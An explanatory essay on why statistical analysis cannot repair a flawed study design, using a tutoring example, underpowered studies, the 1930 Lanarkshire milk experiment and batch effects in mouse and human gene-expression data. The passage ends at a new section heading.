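# Why no statistical test can rescue a poorly designed study, and what that implies for automated experimentation

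## What a test can and cannot know about the study behind the data

The design of a study is everything its researchers settle before the results exist: whom or what they study, how they decide who gets a treatment, what they measure, what they use as a control and how many people, plots or machines they include. Analysis is everything they compute from the data. A statistical test is part of the analysis, and it calculates how surprising the data would be if the treatment had no effect and the assumptions about the design held. Researchers can correct a mistake in the analysis by running it again on the same data, but if the design was flawed, the data may not contain the answer, and they will need information from elsewhere, often from a new study.

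The distinction between design and analysis applies to experiments and to observational studies, in which researchers record who received a treatment without deciding it. *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies* (2019) counts every choice about which data to collect and whom to include as design if it is made before the researcher sees the outcomes. In a randomised trial, design comes first because doctors assign treatments before there are outcomes to measure. In an observational study, the outcomes may already be in a database. *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) observes that analysts of such data have traditionally drawn no clear line between design and analysis, and Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, argues that they should.

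### A study with two groups

Suppose a college wants to know whether a ten-week tutoring course raises marks in a final exam. Fifty students take the course and average 62, while fifty others do not and average 60. The marks in each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the students score within 10 points of their group's average. The question is how much of the 2-point difference the course caused.

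Luck could account for some of the difference, since another hundred students would have given slightly different averages. This sampling error comes from which units the researchers happened to draw or assign, and it shrinks as a study grows. For a difference between two groups of n students each, its typical size, called the standard error, is the standard deviation times √(2/n), which here is 10 × √(2/50) = 2 points. The observed difference is therefore one standard error from zero. The p-value is the share of such studies that would show a difference at least that large in either direction if only luck were at work, which here is about 32%.

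By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, which requires a difference of more than about 1.96 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so here it runs from about −1.9 to 5.9. It contains the effect sizes that a test at the 5% threshold would not reject.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption in the model were correct. "No effect" is only one of those assumptions. The rest concern how the data came about: that chance decided who entered the study or who got the treatment, that the researchers followed their protocol, and that nobody chose to present this result because its p-value was small.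 *P-value, compatibility, and S-value* adds the assumptions that any measurement error is random and that the design, execution, analysis and reporting are free of bias. A very small p-value is evidence that at least one of the assumptions is false, but it doesn't show which.

Confidence intervals depend on the same conditions. As Greenland and colleagues stress, the 95% describes how often intervals computed from valid models would contain the true value in the long run, and an interval from an invalid model has no such guarantee. Nothing in the exam file can settle whether the model is valid, because a column of a hundred marks looks the same whether the college tossed a coin for each student or let the students volunteer.

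### Two colleges, one dataset

The observed difference between two groups equals the effect of the treatment plus the difference the groups would have shown anyway. Part of what they would have shown anyway is luck. The rest is a systematic difference between the kinds of people in each group, which one can call the prior gap:

observed difference = treatment effect + prior gap + sampling error

Randomisation means assigning treatments by chance, so that the groups differ beforehand only by luck. With no systematic gap between them, the standard error describes how far the observed difference is likely to be from the true effect. This works only if nobody overrides the random assignment, as teachers did in the Lanarkshire milk trial of 1930.

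If students volunteer for tutoring, the gap between the groups before tutoring could be almost any size, because keen students sign up, and they do better in exams with or without a tutor. This is called confounding: the groups differ in something other than the treatment that also affects the outcome. Selection bias arises when the units in the data differ systematically from those the question is about, as would happen if the weakest students dropped out before the exam. In laboratories, a batch effect is a difference in measurements caused by when, where or on which machine someone processed the samples. The equivalent for the students would be a lenient examiner for the tutored group and a strict one for the rest. All of these produce bias, which is systematic error that a larger study does not reduce.

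Suppose two colleges, Ashby and Barton, offer the course. At Ashby the course does nothing, and the volunteers are keener than their classmates and would have averaged 62 without it. At Barton the volunteers and their classmates would both have averaged 60, and the course lifts the volunteers to 62. Each college sends a statistician a file with one column for the marks and one for who took the course. In both files the volunteers' marks scatter around 62 and the others' around 60, with a standard deviation of 10. Every possible file is therefore as probable at Ashby as at Barton.

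Whether the statistician next runs a t-test, a regression or a neural network with a billion parameters, the output depends only on the file, so it will have the same distribution at both colleges. If a method correctly returns "no effect" 95% of the time at Ashby, it will also return "no effect" 95% of the time at Barton, where that answer is wrong.

The same reasoning limits confidence intervals. A 95% interval that is valid at both colleges has to contain 0 at least 95% of the time at Ashby and 2 at least 95% of the time at Barton. Since the files are interchangeable, it has to contain both numbers, and so be at least 2 points wide, at least 90% of the time, however many students the colleges enrol. The example uses a prior gap of 2 points, but nothing in the file rules out a gap of 5 or 20.

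The standard interval does not account for this limit and keeps narrowing as the number of students grows. The intervals below are for Ashby, where the true effect is 0, and are calculated for an observed difference of exactly 2 points.

| Students per group | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Chance that such an interval contains the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | −1.9 to 5.9 | 83% |
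| 500 | 0.63 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 11% |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | practically zero |

With 50 students per group, the interval is wide enough to include the right answer most of the time, more or less by accident. With 5,000 per group, the college has a precise estimate of the wrong quantity and a p-value with 22 zeros after the decimal point. That p-value is correct by Greenland and colleagues' definition, because the model being tested assumed both no effect and no prior gap, and that model is false. The reader makes the error by concluding from it that the tutoring works.

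Statisticians call the missing property identification. An effect is identified if one could work it out from unlimited data of the kind the design produces. The effect of tutoring is not identified at either college, because the tutored students were volunteers and the only data are final marks.

Telling Ashby from Barton requires a fact that is not in the file. Suppose someone at Ashby finds entrance exam marks showing that the volunteers were already 2 points ahead before the course began. Subtracting that lead from the 2-point gap after the course gives the right answer, an effect of zero. If all anyone knows is that the earlier gap was between 1 and 3 points, even an enormous study can show only that the effect is between −1 and 1. The common methods of adjustment (regression, matching, weighting) are elaborate versions of this subtraction. They can remove the part of the gap that the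 recorded variables account for. If keen students would have improved faster over the ten weeks even without the course, and nobody measured keenness, that part of the gap stays in the estimate.

### Unbiased and still too small

An unbiased study can still be nearly useless for its question if it is too small. Enough additional data would fix this, whereas adding data to a confounded study makes the wrong answer look more certain. But the sample needed can be very large, and a small study's significant results are misleading in a way that is not visible in its own data.

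The statistician Andrew Gelman and the sociologist David Weakliem made this case in their 2009 article "Of Beauty, Sex, and Power", which criticized the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa's claim that attractive parents have more daughters. Kanazawa used data on 2,972 respondents to an American health survey, each rated for attractiveness from 1 to 5. Among parents in the top category, 56% of first children were girls, compared with 48% among everyone else, a difference of 8 percentage points with a p-value of 0.015.

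What a study of this size could have found depends on its power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. "Detects" usually means reaching statistical significance. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) take the effect size from outside the study. In the literature on births, variation by race, parental age, birth order, season and similar factors ranges from less than 0.3 to about 2 percentage points, and they judge that any true difference by looks is probably under 0.3 points.

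In a study of 3,000 births, split equally between attractive and unattractive parents, the difference between the groups in a proportion close to one half has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/n), which is about 1.8 percentage points with n = 1,500 births per group. Significance requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 × 1.8, or about 3.6 points. If the true difference is 0.3 points, any significant result must either overstate it about twelvefold or more, or get the direction wrong. The study's power is about 5%, barely above the rate of significant results it would produce if looks made no difference.

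To have 80% power, the standard in public health research, a study needs the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. For an effect of 0.3 percentage points, the standard error must fall to about 0.107 percentage points. Solving 0.5 × √(2/n) = 0.00107 gives roughly 435,000 births per group, or about 870,000 in all, which is 290 times as many as Kanazawa had.

The actual comparison was weaker than an equal split because it set a small top category against everyone else. Its standard error was 3.3 percentage points. Gelman and Carlin calculate that if the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result from this design would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and would overstate the difference by an expected factor of 25. Even if the true difference were 1 point, which they consider much too large to be realistic, a significant result would have a 19% chance of the wrong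 sign and an expected eightfold exaggeration.

The analysis was also a problem, because the published result depended on comparing the top attractiveness category with the other four combined. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (2017) reports a regression over the whole range of ratings, which gives a difference of 3.0 points for a 2-point difference in looks, with a standard error of 2.7, and so is not significant. Trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result is p-hacking, and researchers can do something close to it unintentionally by choosing the comparison after looking at the data. Here a better analysis removes the support for the claim, but 3,000 births are too few for any analysis to show whether attractive parents have slightly more daughters, slightly fewer or the same number. Gelman, answering readers' letters in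 American Scientist (2009), wrote that a study of this size had no serious hope of finding effects of 0.1 to 1 point.

The usual check, a power calculation based on the observed effect, misses all this. With the observed 8 points and a standard error of 3.3, it gives a power of about 68%, which looks respectable. If the true effect is 0.3 points, the power is 5%. The calculation needs a realistic effect size from outside the study, and finding one takes some work. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) suggests thinking first about how the effect varies from person to person and only then about its average. If a treatment does a lot for one patient in ten and nothing for the rest, the average effect is a tenth of the effect on those who benefit.

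The same problem occurs in randomised trials, not only in odd claims about beauty. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median power of the randomised trials it covers was 0.13, and that a trial with that power which reaches significance can be expected to overstate its effect by a factor of 2.9. Random assignment is the best protection against a prior gap between groups, but it does not prevent this exaggeration. Low power is not always a design mistake, because some of these trials were not designed to detect the effect they turned out to have, but a significant result can be expected to overstate the effect either way.

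An exaggerated estimate can also distort the next study. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes an early trial that reports a hazard ratio of 0.65, meaning that patients on the drug suffer the event at 65% of the rate in the control group. Researchers use this figure to plan a confirmatory trial with 500 patients, but the true ratio is 0.92. The number of events a trial needs is proportional to the inverse square of the logarithm of the hazard ratio, so the confirmatory trial should have been planned for about 27 times as many events. Its result is negative, and people conclude that the drug's effect failed to replicate, although neither trial provided much evidence about the drug.

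Large studies of small effects need better designs than small studies of large ones, because even a small bias can be as large as the effect they are looking for. In a study of 870,000 births looking for a difference of 0.3 points, any bias of 0.3 points would be a concern. Such a bias could arise if raters judged parents of one ethnic group more harshly than another and the sex ratio at birth also differed slightly between the groups. In a study of 3,000 births, the random error would be much larger than that bias.

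### The price of trying again

Once data are stored, anyone with access can reanalyse them with different methods, as many times as they like. *Sex difference analyses under scrutiny*, which urges scientists to share their data so that others can correct statistical errors, concedes that the burden on whoever does the reanalysis is not trivial. But that burden is mostly working time, and it hardly depends on how much the original data cost to collect.

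A new study needs new subjects, new measurements and usually new funding, and it takes as long as the process it studies. Studying a ten-week course takes ten weeks plus an exam, and a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks has to run long enough for heart attacks to occur. Halving the standard error takes four times as many subjects. Some events and periods can't be studied again once they have passed, such as the first months of an epidemic, a particular election, or the time before most people in a profession had used a new tool.

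A different set of existing records can sometimes replace a new study. Gelman acknowledges in his American Scientist reply that large census databases might reveal tiny differences in sex ratio. The United States alone records about 4 million births a year, nearly five times the 870,000 in the calculation above. But birth records do not include a rating of the parents' looks. Someone would still have to collect those ratings, which is a matter of study design.

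When records are plentiful, researchers can also use some of them to get the design right. *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies* proposes setting aside part of the data as a pilot, examining the outcomes there to improve the plan, and excluding those cases from the final analysis. A pilot still cannot add a variable that nobody recorded.

How much a bad design matters therefore depends on how hard it is to run another study. *Design and interpretation of studies* (2015) says that where researchers can design studies and collect data quickly, a flexible sequence of simple studies may be feasible. A baker who tests a recipe badly can test it again the next day, but a badly designed ten-year drug trial could take another ten years to repeat.

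Automation makes it easier both to analyze data and to collect more, but not equally. An AI agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps by running code or using other tools, can repeat an analysis hundreds of times in an afternoon, though repeating an analysis was already fairly easy. A self-driving laboratory, a robotic laboratory in which software chooses the next experiment from the results so far, can make new data easier to collect, at least for samples that fit inside its equipment. Whether either system produces better study designs is a separate question.

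### Fisher's post-mortem and two versions of the claim

In 1938, Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who had brought random assignment into agricultural field trials, told the first Indian Statistical Conference in Calcutta that researchers who consult a statistician only after the experiment are often merely asking for a post-mortem. The statistician, he said, "can perhaps say what the experiment died of." The remark is more qualified than its reputation suggests, because Fisher said "often" and still left the statistician a useful job. A good analysis can show what went wrong even when it cannot fix it.

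Half a century later, *By Design* (Light, Singer and Willett, 1990) offered a non-technical guide for people planning research on colleges. One of its more than fifty examples is whether joining a more academic fraternity improves a student's performance. This raises the same problem as the tutoring example, because students and fraternities choose each other. Light and colleagues write in the preface, "You can't fix by analysis what you bungled by design," which is Fisher's point without his qualifications.

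Later writers have mostly kept to the blunt version. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that "there is no way statistical estimators can recover from poor design." *Transcriptomic Studies of Malaria*, a review of research on gene activity in infected patients, is slightly milder. It says that if researchers did not design a study to answer the question, no novel statistics and no amount of data mining are likely to answer it. *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts*, a guide for statisticians who referee medical papers, lists a mismatch between design and aim among the irreparable faults, because fixing it would require a new study. Its example is a study that measures an exposure after the outcome has occurred, so the illness may have changed the exposure.

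Some people claim that nothing can rescue a badly designed study. A weaker claim is that a rescue needs information from outside the flawed data.

The argument from Ashby and Barton supports only the weaker claim. It shows that the two colleges can't be told apart from the exam file alone, but can be once the entrance marks are added. The strong claim becomes true by definition if we say that a college which kept entrance marks had a decent design all along, and it then doesn't help someone with a flawed dataset decide whether to look for the entrance marks. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* is closer to the weaker claim than its most quotable sentence suggests, since it goes on to describe causal insights as consequences of the assumptions that researchers can justify about their data.

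Assumptions need watching because they enter a calculation in the same way as facts. A statistician who assumes that Ashby's volunteers were 2 points ahead gets the same zero as one who has looked it up, and the two papers might be hard to tell apart. The weaker claim therefore implies that every apparent rescue relies on either outside information or an assumption used in its place, and that the corrected answer will be as reliable as that information or assumption.

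The algebra doesn't show how often such information exists, whether people can get it for less than the price of a new study, or how they would know that it was good enough. The last question is awkward because checking a correction requires the right answer, which usually comes from the better study that the correction was supposed to make unnecessary. The most useful evidence therefore comes from flawed studies where somebody later ran the better study, or where an independent count of the same quantity became available.

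## The Lanarkshire milk experiment: random assignment undone by teachers

Sixty-seven schools in Lanarkshire, an industrial county in Scotland, began giving about 10,000 pupils three-quarters of a pint of milk a day in February 1930. About 10,000 others in the same schools got no milk and served as controls. Staff weighed and measured the children at the start and again in June. The trial cost about £7,500. According to *A Great Experiment* (1931), a newspaper summary of the official report, £5,000 of this came from the Empire Marketing Board, which promoted food from Britain and its empire.

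Smaller Scottish trials had already found that children given milk grew faster. The Secretary of State for Scotland told Parliament that those results justified a trial large enough "to give conclusive results" (Hansard, *Milk ration investigation schools*, 1930).

Gerald Leighton and Peter McKinlay, who wrote the official report, worked from 17,159 usable records. They concluded that milk speeds up growth in height and weight, and that raw and pasteurised milk do so equally well. In *The Lanarkshire Milk Experiment* (Student, 1931), the statistician William Sealy Gosset, who published as "Student", praised the trial's organisation but argued that it had produced no valid estimate of either the benefit of milk or the difference between the two kinds.

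### How the groups came to differ

Head teachers chose the children, in some schools by ballot and in others by alphabetical order. Pollock (2005), in *Two controlled trials of supplementary feeding of British school children*, quotes the advice they had received that both groups should represent the average child. If a group then seemed to have too many well-fed or ill-nourished children, the teachers substituted others "in order to obtain a more level selection".

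The substitutions had the opposite effect. At the start of the trial, the controls were ahead of the milk groups by about three months' growth in weight and four months' growth in height. With thousands of children in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation. The controls were taller on average than either milk group in six of the seven age bands for boys and in all seven for girls (Senn, 2022, *Student and the Lanarkshire milk experiment*).

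Student suggested that the teachers felt the poorer children needed the milk more and unintentionally put too many of them in the milk group. He had no direct evidence of this, though the newspaper summary mentions "almost universal regret" that some children got no milk.

Leighton had already seen a comparison distorted by giving milk to the neediest children. *Milk Consumption and the Growth of School Children* (Leighton and Clark, 1929) describes a doctor who ranked groups of children by how well nourished they looked, without knowing which groups had received milk. The milk groups ranked highest in five of his six inspections. They did not in the sixth, because whoever chose the groups there had made the best-nourished children the controls and given the milk to those who seemed to need it most. In Lanarkshire, an assignment check like those that online testing platforms now run automatically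 could have found the imbalance in February, when there was still time to draw lots again.

### What the starting measurements could repair

The difference in height between the groups at the start was far larger than the effect of the milk. By the report's figures, milk increased the children's growth in height by 8 to 10% over four months, but the controls began four months' growth ahead. Anyone who compared only the heights in June would have found the milk drinkers shorter and might have concluded that milk stunts growth.

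Since they had the starting heights, Leighton and McKinlay could deal with this by comparing gains. That is a special case of a more general adjustment:

adjusted difference = difference in final height − b × difference in starting height

Here b is the extra final height associated with each extra inch of starting height, among children treated alike. Comparing gains is the same as setting b to 1. Leighton and McKinlay found only small correlations between starting size and growth, so b was close to 1. Senn accepts that comparing gains was therefore nearly as precise as the full adjustment, which hardly anyone used in 1930.

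Leighton and McKinlay took the small correlations to mean that the uneven selection had done no harm. Student replied that this argument would have been good if the teachers had selected children by height and weight. If they went by a general impression of who was poor or underfed, two children of the same height could still differ in ways that affected the result. An underfed child might benefit more from the milk, in which case the trial overstates what milk does for the average pupil. But an underfed child might also grow more slowly with or without milk, and Pollock thinks the selection probably biased the comparison against milk. Nobody recorded the teachers' impressions, so an analyst can't correct for this part of the initial difference between the groups, and even the direction of the remaining bias is uncertain.

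Ethel Elderton, a statistician at University College London, took the adjustment about as far as the records allowed. In *The Lanarkshire Milk Experiment*, Elderton (1933) searched the original cards for pairs of one milk drinker and one control who had the same sex and recorded height and were within 8 ounces in weight and a month in age, and found 1,340 pairs. The controls in these pairs grew about 0.7 inches on average, and the milk drinkers grew between 0.06 and 0.13 inches more, depending on their sex and the kind of milk.

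This analysis left out very short and very tall children because they had no match, so its results apply only to children of ordinary size. Elderton also acknowledged that she knew nothing about the children's general physical condition, which Student thought had guided the teachers' choices. Senn doubts that adjusting for the measured variables would remove the bias.

Student thought that milk probably helped and that a substantial part of the height difference was real, but he admitted that this rested on "mere authority and guesswork" because the groups were not random. The earlier Scottish trials also suggested that milk helped. Orr (1928) reported in *Influence of Amount of Milk Consumption on the Rate of Growth* that children given milk grew 1.47 inches in seven months, compared with 1.21 for the others. The next year the researchers swapped some of the diets. Five-year-olds in Glasgow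 who went from biscuits to skimmed milk grew 1.45 inches, up from 1.10 the year before, and those who went from skimmed milk to biscuits grew 1.35, down from 1.50. Selection is less likely to bias this comparison because each group serves as its own control, but Pollock notes that the number of children must have been small and that nobody applied a statistical test.

### Winter clothes and summer clothes

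Staff weighed the children in their indoor clothes in February and again in June. Student estimated that the older ones wore about a pound less in June. Poor children had fewer clothes to leave off, so the better-off controls probably shed more. In a properly randomised trial, both groups would have shed the same weight of clothing on average, and the difference between them would have been unaffected.

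Suppose milk does nothing and every child actually gains 24 ounces in the four months. At the final weighing, the controls wear 16 ounces less clothing than at the first, and the poorer children in the milk group wear 12 ounces less.

| | Controls | Milk group |
|---|---|---|
| True gain (ounces) | 24 | 24 |
| Clothing left off by June | 16 | 12 |
| Gain shown by the scales | 8 | 12 |

The milk group appears to gain 4 ounces more than the controls, an advantage of 50%.

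The real results look similar. Milk appeared to add only 8 to 10% to growth in height, but 30% to boys' growth in weight and 45% to girls'. The advantage in weight was 9 to 13% for the younger children and 73 to 78% for the older ones, who had more clothing to shed. Student took this pattern as support for his explanation.

But some of the contrast would appear even if both groups shed the same weight. If each shed 16 ounces and milk raised the true gain from 24 ounces to 26, the measured gains would be 8 and 10 ounces, and a true advantage of 8% would look like 25%. The high percentages therefore don't prove that the controls shed more than the milk group.

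Correcting for clothing would require its average weight in each group at both weighings, which nobody in Lanarkshire recorded. Elderton could not recover it by pairing children either. Among her controls, 19% of the boys and 25% of the girls apparently lost weight over four months in which they should have gained more than a pound. She wished that someone had weighed them undressed.

The earlier trials had handled clothing better. Orr's team estimated the average weight of the children's clothing each month and corrected for it, and a year later Clark listed every garment each child wore at each weighing. But Clark averaged the clothing over all boys and all girls, so her correction would have needed a change for Lanarkshire to account for any difference in clothing between the milk group and the controls.

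### Raw against pasteurised

Each school received only one kind of milk, raw or pasteurised, because it would have been hard to make sure that as many as 200 children got the right kind every day. Nobody drew lots to decide which schools got which kind. Leighton and McKinlay then pooled the controls from all the schools into a single group.

If children at the raw-milk schools grew faster for some other reason, such as living in a more prosperous district, a direct comparison of the two milk groups credits the difference to raw milk. A better analysis compares each milk group with the controls in its own schools:

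(raw − controls in raw-milk schools) − (pasteurised − controls in pasteurised-milk schools)

Anything that affects all the children in a school equally cancels out of the calculation, but the result would still be wrong if teachers at the raw-milk schools had favoured poor children more strongly than teachers elsewhere. The calculation could not be done from the published tables, which did not separate the schools, though Student noted that the figures for each school should still be in the archives. Senn observes that Elderton, who had the cards, did not use the information about schools either.

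Assigning milk by school also reduces precision. Suppose each kind of milk went to 33 schools with 135 milk drinkers each, and the variance in growth between schools was one-twentieth of the variance between pupils at the same school. By Senn's formulas, the standard error of a direct comparison between raw and pasteurised milk would then be about 2.7 times what a calculation that ignores schools would give. Nearly 4,500 children per group would provide about as much information as 600 per group assigned individually.

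The agricultural scientist Stephen Bartlett challenged the official conclusion early in 1931, and in April he and Ronald Fisher published a re-analysis in *Nature*. By Student's account, they found definite evidence that raw milk was better than pasteurised for both height and weight, but noted that no school had received both kinds of milk. Student replied that the conclusion would follow if the raw and pasteurised groups were random samples from the same population, but that they were not. He believed raw milk was better, but he didn't think this experiment could show it.

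The exchange is odd because Fisher was the leading advocate of random assignment, while Student preferred systematic layouts for field trials. The two later quarrelled publicly over this. Senn calls the *Nature* note "not particularly impressive", but acknowledges that Fisher had only the published summaries to work with.

Elderton also matched 337 pairs of raw and pasteurised milk drinkers directly, and found no evidence that either kind of milk was better. In an appendix to her paper, the statistician Karl Pearson combined her results across age groups and concluded that raw milk seemed to make girls, but not boys, grow taller. Analyses of the same trial had now produced three answers: no difference, an advantage for raw milk, and an advantage only for girls' height. *Milk for Children* (1934), a newspaper report of an article in the British Medical Journal, presents Elderton's work as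 independent confirmation that there was no difference, and leaves out Pearson's appendix.

### Fifty pairs of twins

Student recommended that anyone repeating the trial at full size pair similar children and toss a coin to decide which of them got milk. If that was too difficult, teachers could draw lots. But he doubted that anyone would dispute the value of milk, and if the real question was how raw milk compared with pasteurised, he proposed a much cheaper plan.

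Student expected to find 200 to 300 pairs of twins among Lanarkshire's schoolchildren. Of 200 pairs, about 50 would be identical and another 75 would be non-identical but of the same sex. A coin toss would decide which twin in each same-sex pair drank raw milk and which drank pasteurised, and staff would weigh both twins undressed every week. He claimed that the 50 identical pairs alone would give more reliable results than the 20,000 children had. He put the cost at £75 to £150, or 1 to 2% of the cost of the original experiment.

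Pairing identical twins helps because they share their genes, and usually their home and meals, so the difference between them leaves out most of what makes one child grow faster than another. If growth has standard deviation σ across children and correlation r between twins, the average difference over m pairs has a standard error of σ√(2(1 − r)/m). For two groups of n unrelated children each, it is σ√(2/n). These are equal when n = m/(1 − r), so 50 pairs give the same precision as 500 children per group at a correlation of 0.9, and 5,000 per group at 0.99.

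Student gave no calculation for his claim. For 50 pairs of twins to match a perfectly randomised trial of 5,000 children per group, the twins' growth over four months would have to correlate at 0.99, which would be hard to reach because measurement error alone would lower the correlation. But given the differences between schools assumed above, the actual trial was only about as precise as a perfectly randomised trial of 600 children per group, and 50 pairs would match that at a correlation of about 0.92. The twin study would also avoid the actual trial's biases, provided that everyone accepted the coin toss. A parent free to choose might give the supposedly better milk to the frailer twin.

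Using twins posed practical difficulties. Student expected mischievous twins to swap places, and he suggested marking a fingernail with indelible ink instead of taking fingerprints, which some people associated with crime. *Statistical science* (2017) adds that twins might not respond to milk as other children do. Elderton thought identical twins were too scarce and too hard to tell from other twins with certainty. Student's plan partly allowed for this by including every same-sex pair. Schools with twins would also have had to handle both kinds of milk, an arrangement the original organisers had avoided.

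The twin plan also included no children without milk, so it could not have shown whether the government should supply any. Testing that would again have required teachers to withhold milk from children who seemed to need it. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018) suggests that a compromise might have worked in Lanarkshire, in which children are ranked by need, the neediest get milk, the best off get none, and a lottery decides for those in between. The lottery gives a fair comparison only for the children in the middle, but the teachers would have had to write down the ranking, so an analyst would know why every other child got milk or went without.

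## Gene and microbe studies in which the groups were processed separately

In Lanarkshire each school received only one kind of milk, so a difference between raw and pasteurised milk could also have been a difference between schools. Batch effects can create the same problem in the laboratory, even after biologists have collected good samples. One chip, for example, might make a gene look more active than it is in every sample on it. If each batch contains the same mix of patients and healthy people, this error mostly cancels out of the comparison. If the patients are in one batch and the healthy people in another, the error looks like an effect of the disease.

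### Twelve minus ten

Suppose laboratory A measures the activity of a gene in all the patients and gets an average of 12, while laboratory B measures all the healthy controls and gets 10. Leaving sampling error aside:

12 − 10 = biological effect + laboratory effect

Any two numbers that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. Here are three such pairs, with what each laboratory would find if it also measured the other group:

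| Biological effect | Laboratory effect | Controls measured in A | Patients measured in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 0 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | −3 | 7 | 15 |

In the first row, the disease accounts for the whole difference, and in the second it has no effect. In the third, its effect is much larger than the data suggest, but laboratory A's readings are 3 units too low. As with Ashby and Barton, more data of the same kind would not show which row is true.

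A regression cannot separate the two effects either, because the column marking who is a patient is identical to the column marking which samples went to laboratory A. This is called complete confounding. Many programs drop one of the columns and report the whole difference as the effect of the other. Irizarry (2015) makes the same argument in *Is it species or is it batch?*, using an example where effects of 7 and 3 fit exactly as well as 3 and 7, and warns that none of the usual correction programs can help.

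The last two columns of the table show how extra measurements can distinguish between the rows. If laboratory A measures a few controls and gets about 7, only the third row fits. This result rules out the other rows only if the laboratory effect is the same for patients and controls. Laboratory B can test that assumption by measuring a few patients, and should get about 15 if it holds.

If each laboratory processes a few samples from the other group, the group difference can be separated from the laboratory effect, but the estimate is still imprecise. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, give a formula for the effective sample size of such a layout. A laboratory that measures a patients and c controls contributes a × c/(a + c), and the contributions add up across laboratories. Suppose two laboratories share 100 patients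 and 100 controls, and each gets 95 of one group and 5 of the other. Each contributes 95 × 5/100 = 4.75, for a total of 9.5. With 50 of each group in each laboratory, the total is 50. The lopsided study therefore processes 200 samples but is only as precise as an evenly divided study with 38. Irizarry recommends assigning samples to batches at random because nobody can predict every source of unwanted variation. Some laboratories now leave this assignment to robots.

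### Mouse and human tissues on different machines

Liver and kidney cells carry the same genes but use them to different degrees. Biologists measure this gene expression by counting the RNA copies that cells make from each gene. Earlier studies had mostly found that gene expression in a human liver is more similar to gene expression in a mouse liver than in a human kidney. This is one reason to think mice are useful for studying human organs.

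Lin, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of the transcriptional landscapes between human and mouse tissues*, reported that for many sets of genes, a tissue resembled other tissues of its own species more than the same tissue in the other species. Their work was part of Mouse ENCODE, a project to catalogue the working parts of the mouse genome. Because different laboratories had handled the two species in older data, they relied on new data from 13 tissues of each species, which a single laboratory had processed with a single protocol.

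A 2005 study had reached a similar conclusion, which Irizarry says later researchers traced to the use of a different measuring chip for each species. Even a small batch effect can dominate this kind of comparison, because it can affect thousands of genes at once. The usual measure of distance adds up squared differences, so a shift of 1 unit in each of 10,000 genes separates two samples as much as a shift of 10 units in each of 100 genes.

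Lin and colleagues had not reported which samples shared a sequencing machine. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, inferred this from the labels that the machines attach to each read (the sequence of one short fragment). The 26 samples were sequenced in five batches on four machines. Two batches contained only human tissues, two contained only mouse tissues, and one contained both, so species and batch were almost the same variable.

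Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first reproduced the original pattern, in which samples grouped mostly by species. They then used ComBat, a popular program that estimates how far each batch shifts each gene's measurements and removes that shift. Afterward, the samples grouped largely by tissue. The species did not separate along any of the five dimensions that captured the most variation (56% in total), but they did along the sixth, which captured another 6%. The two researchers also changed several other steps of the analysis, but only the batch correction made a drastic difference.

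This does not show that Lin and colleagues were wrong. When species and batch nearly coincide, removing the batch differences also removes most of the species differences, whether they came from biology or from the machines. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man acknowledged this and called the original conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong". Irizarry, who refereed the paper, asked why they had applied the correction at all, and Gilad agreed in the published reply that it was "futile" with this design. Another referee, Michael Eisen, saw the corrected plots as illustrations of the flaw, not as results. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man also admitted that they found grouping by tissue more intuitive and would have accepted most reasonable choices that favoured it. That preference matters more than usual here because the data can't be used to test it.

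Irizarry suggested using the existing data to compare the two mouse machines with each other and the two human lanes with each other. Large differences would show that batch effects were big enough to matter, but small ones would not rule them out, since the machines used for the human samples might still differ from those used for the mice. Gilad declined, arguing that it was up to the consortium to exclude a technical explanation.

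More usefully, Lin and colleagues sequenced their prepared samples again in a different layout. The blog post *mouse human transcriptomics and batch effects* dates Gilad's first public criticism, on Twitter, to 28 April 2015. By 26 May, Lin had reported that the samples still separated by species in the new layout. Irizarry took this as evidence that machines and lanes did not explain the original result. The team could repeat the sequencing fairly quickly because it could reuse the RNA it had already prepared.

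For the same reason, the repeat could not correct anything that had gone wrong before sequencing. Lior Pachter, another of Gilad and Mizrahi-Man's referees, noted that apart from the ovaries and testes, the human tissues came from males and the mouse tissues from females. A fourth referee, Mick Watson, saw signs that the tissues had been prepared differently. For example, the human samples contained a lot of ribosomal RNA, which the preparation should have removed. Separating the effects of these differences from the effects of species would require new tissue.

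Sudmant, Alexis and Burge (2015), in *Meta-analysis of RNA-seq expression data across species, tissues and studies*, compared the two rounds of sequencing by the share of samples that were closest to the same tissue in the other species, rather than to another tissue in the same species. Depending on the method, this share was 26 to 50% in the original data and 41 to 67% in the repeat. So the first round probably did exaggerate the difference between species, but it did not account for all of that difference.

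Much of the rest came from the choice of tissues. Lin and colleagues had included many tissues that resemble each other, and Sudmant and colleagues found the same resemblances in an independent collection of human samples. When Sudmant and colleagues kept only the five tissues that all the studies had in common, more than 71% of the samples in the repeat data matched by tissue. Breschi, Djebali and colleagues (2016), in *Gene-specific patterns of expression variation across organs and species*, found that Lin's samples grouped by organ when they used the five organs with many organ-specific genes, and by species when they used the five with the fewest. Even a perfectly balanced sequencing run would therefore not have settled whether tissues group more by organ or by species, because the answer depends on which tissues and genes one compares.

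### Corrections that use the group labels

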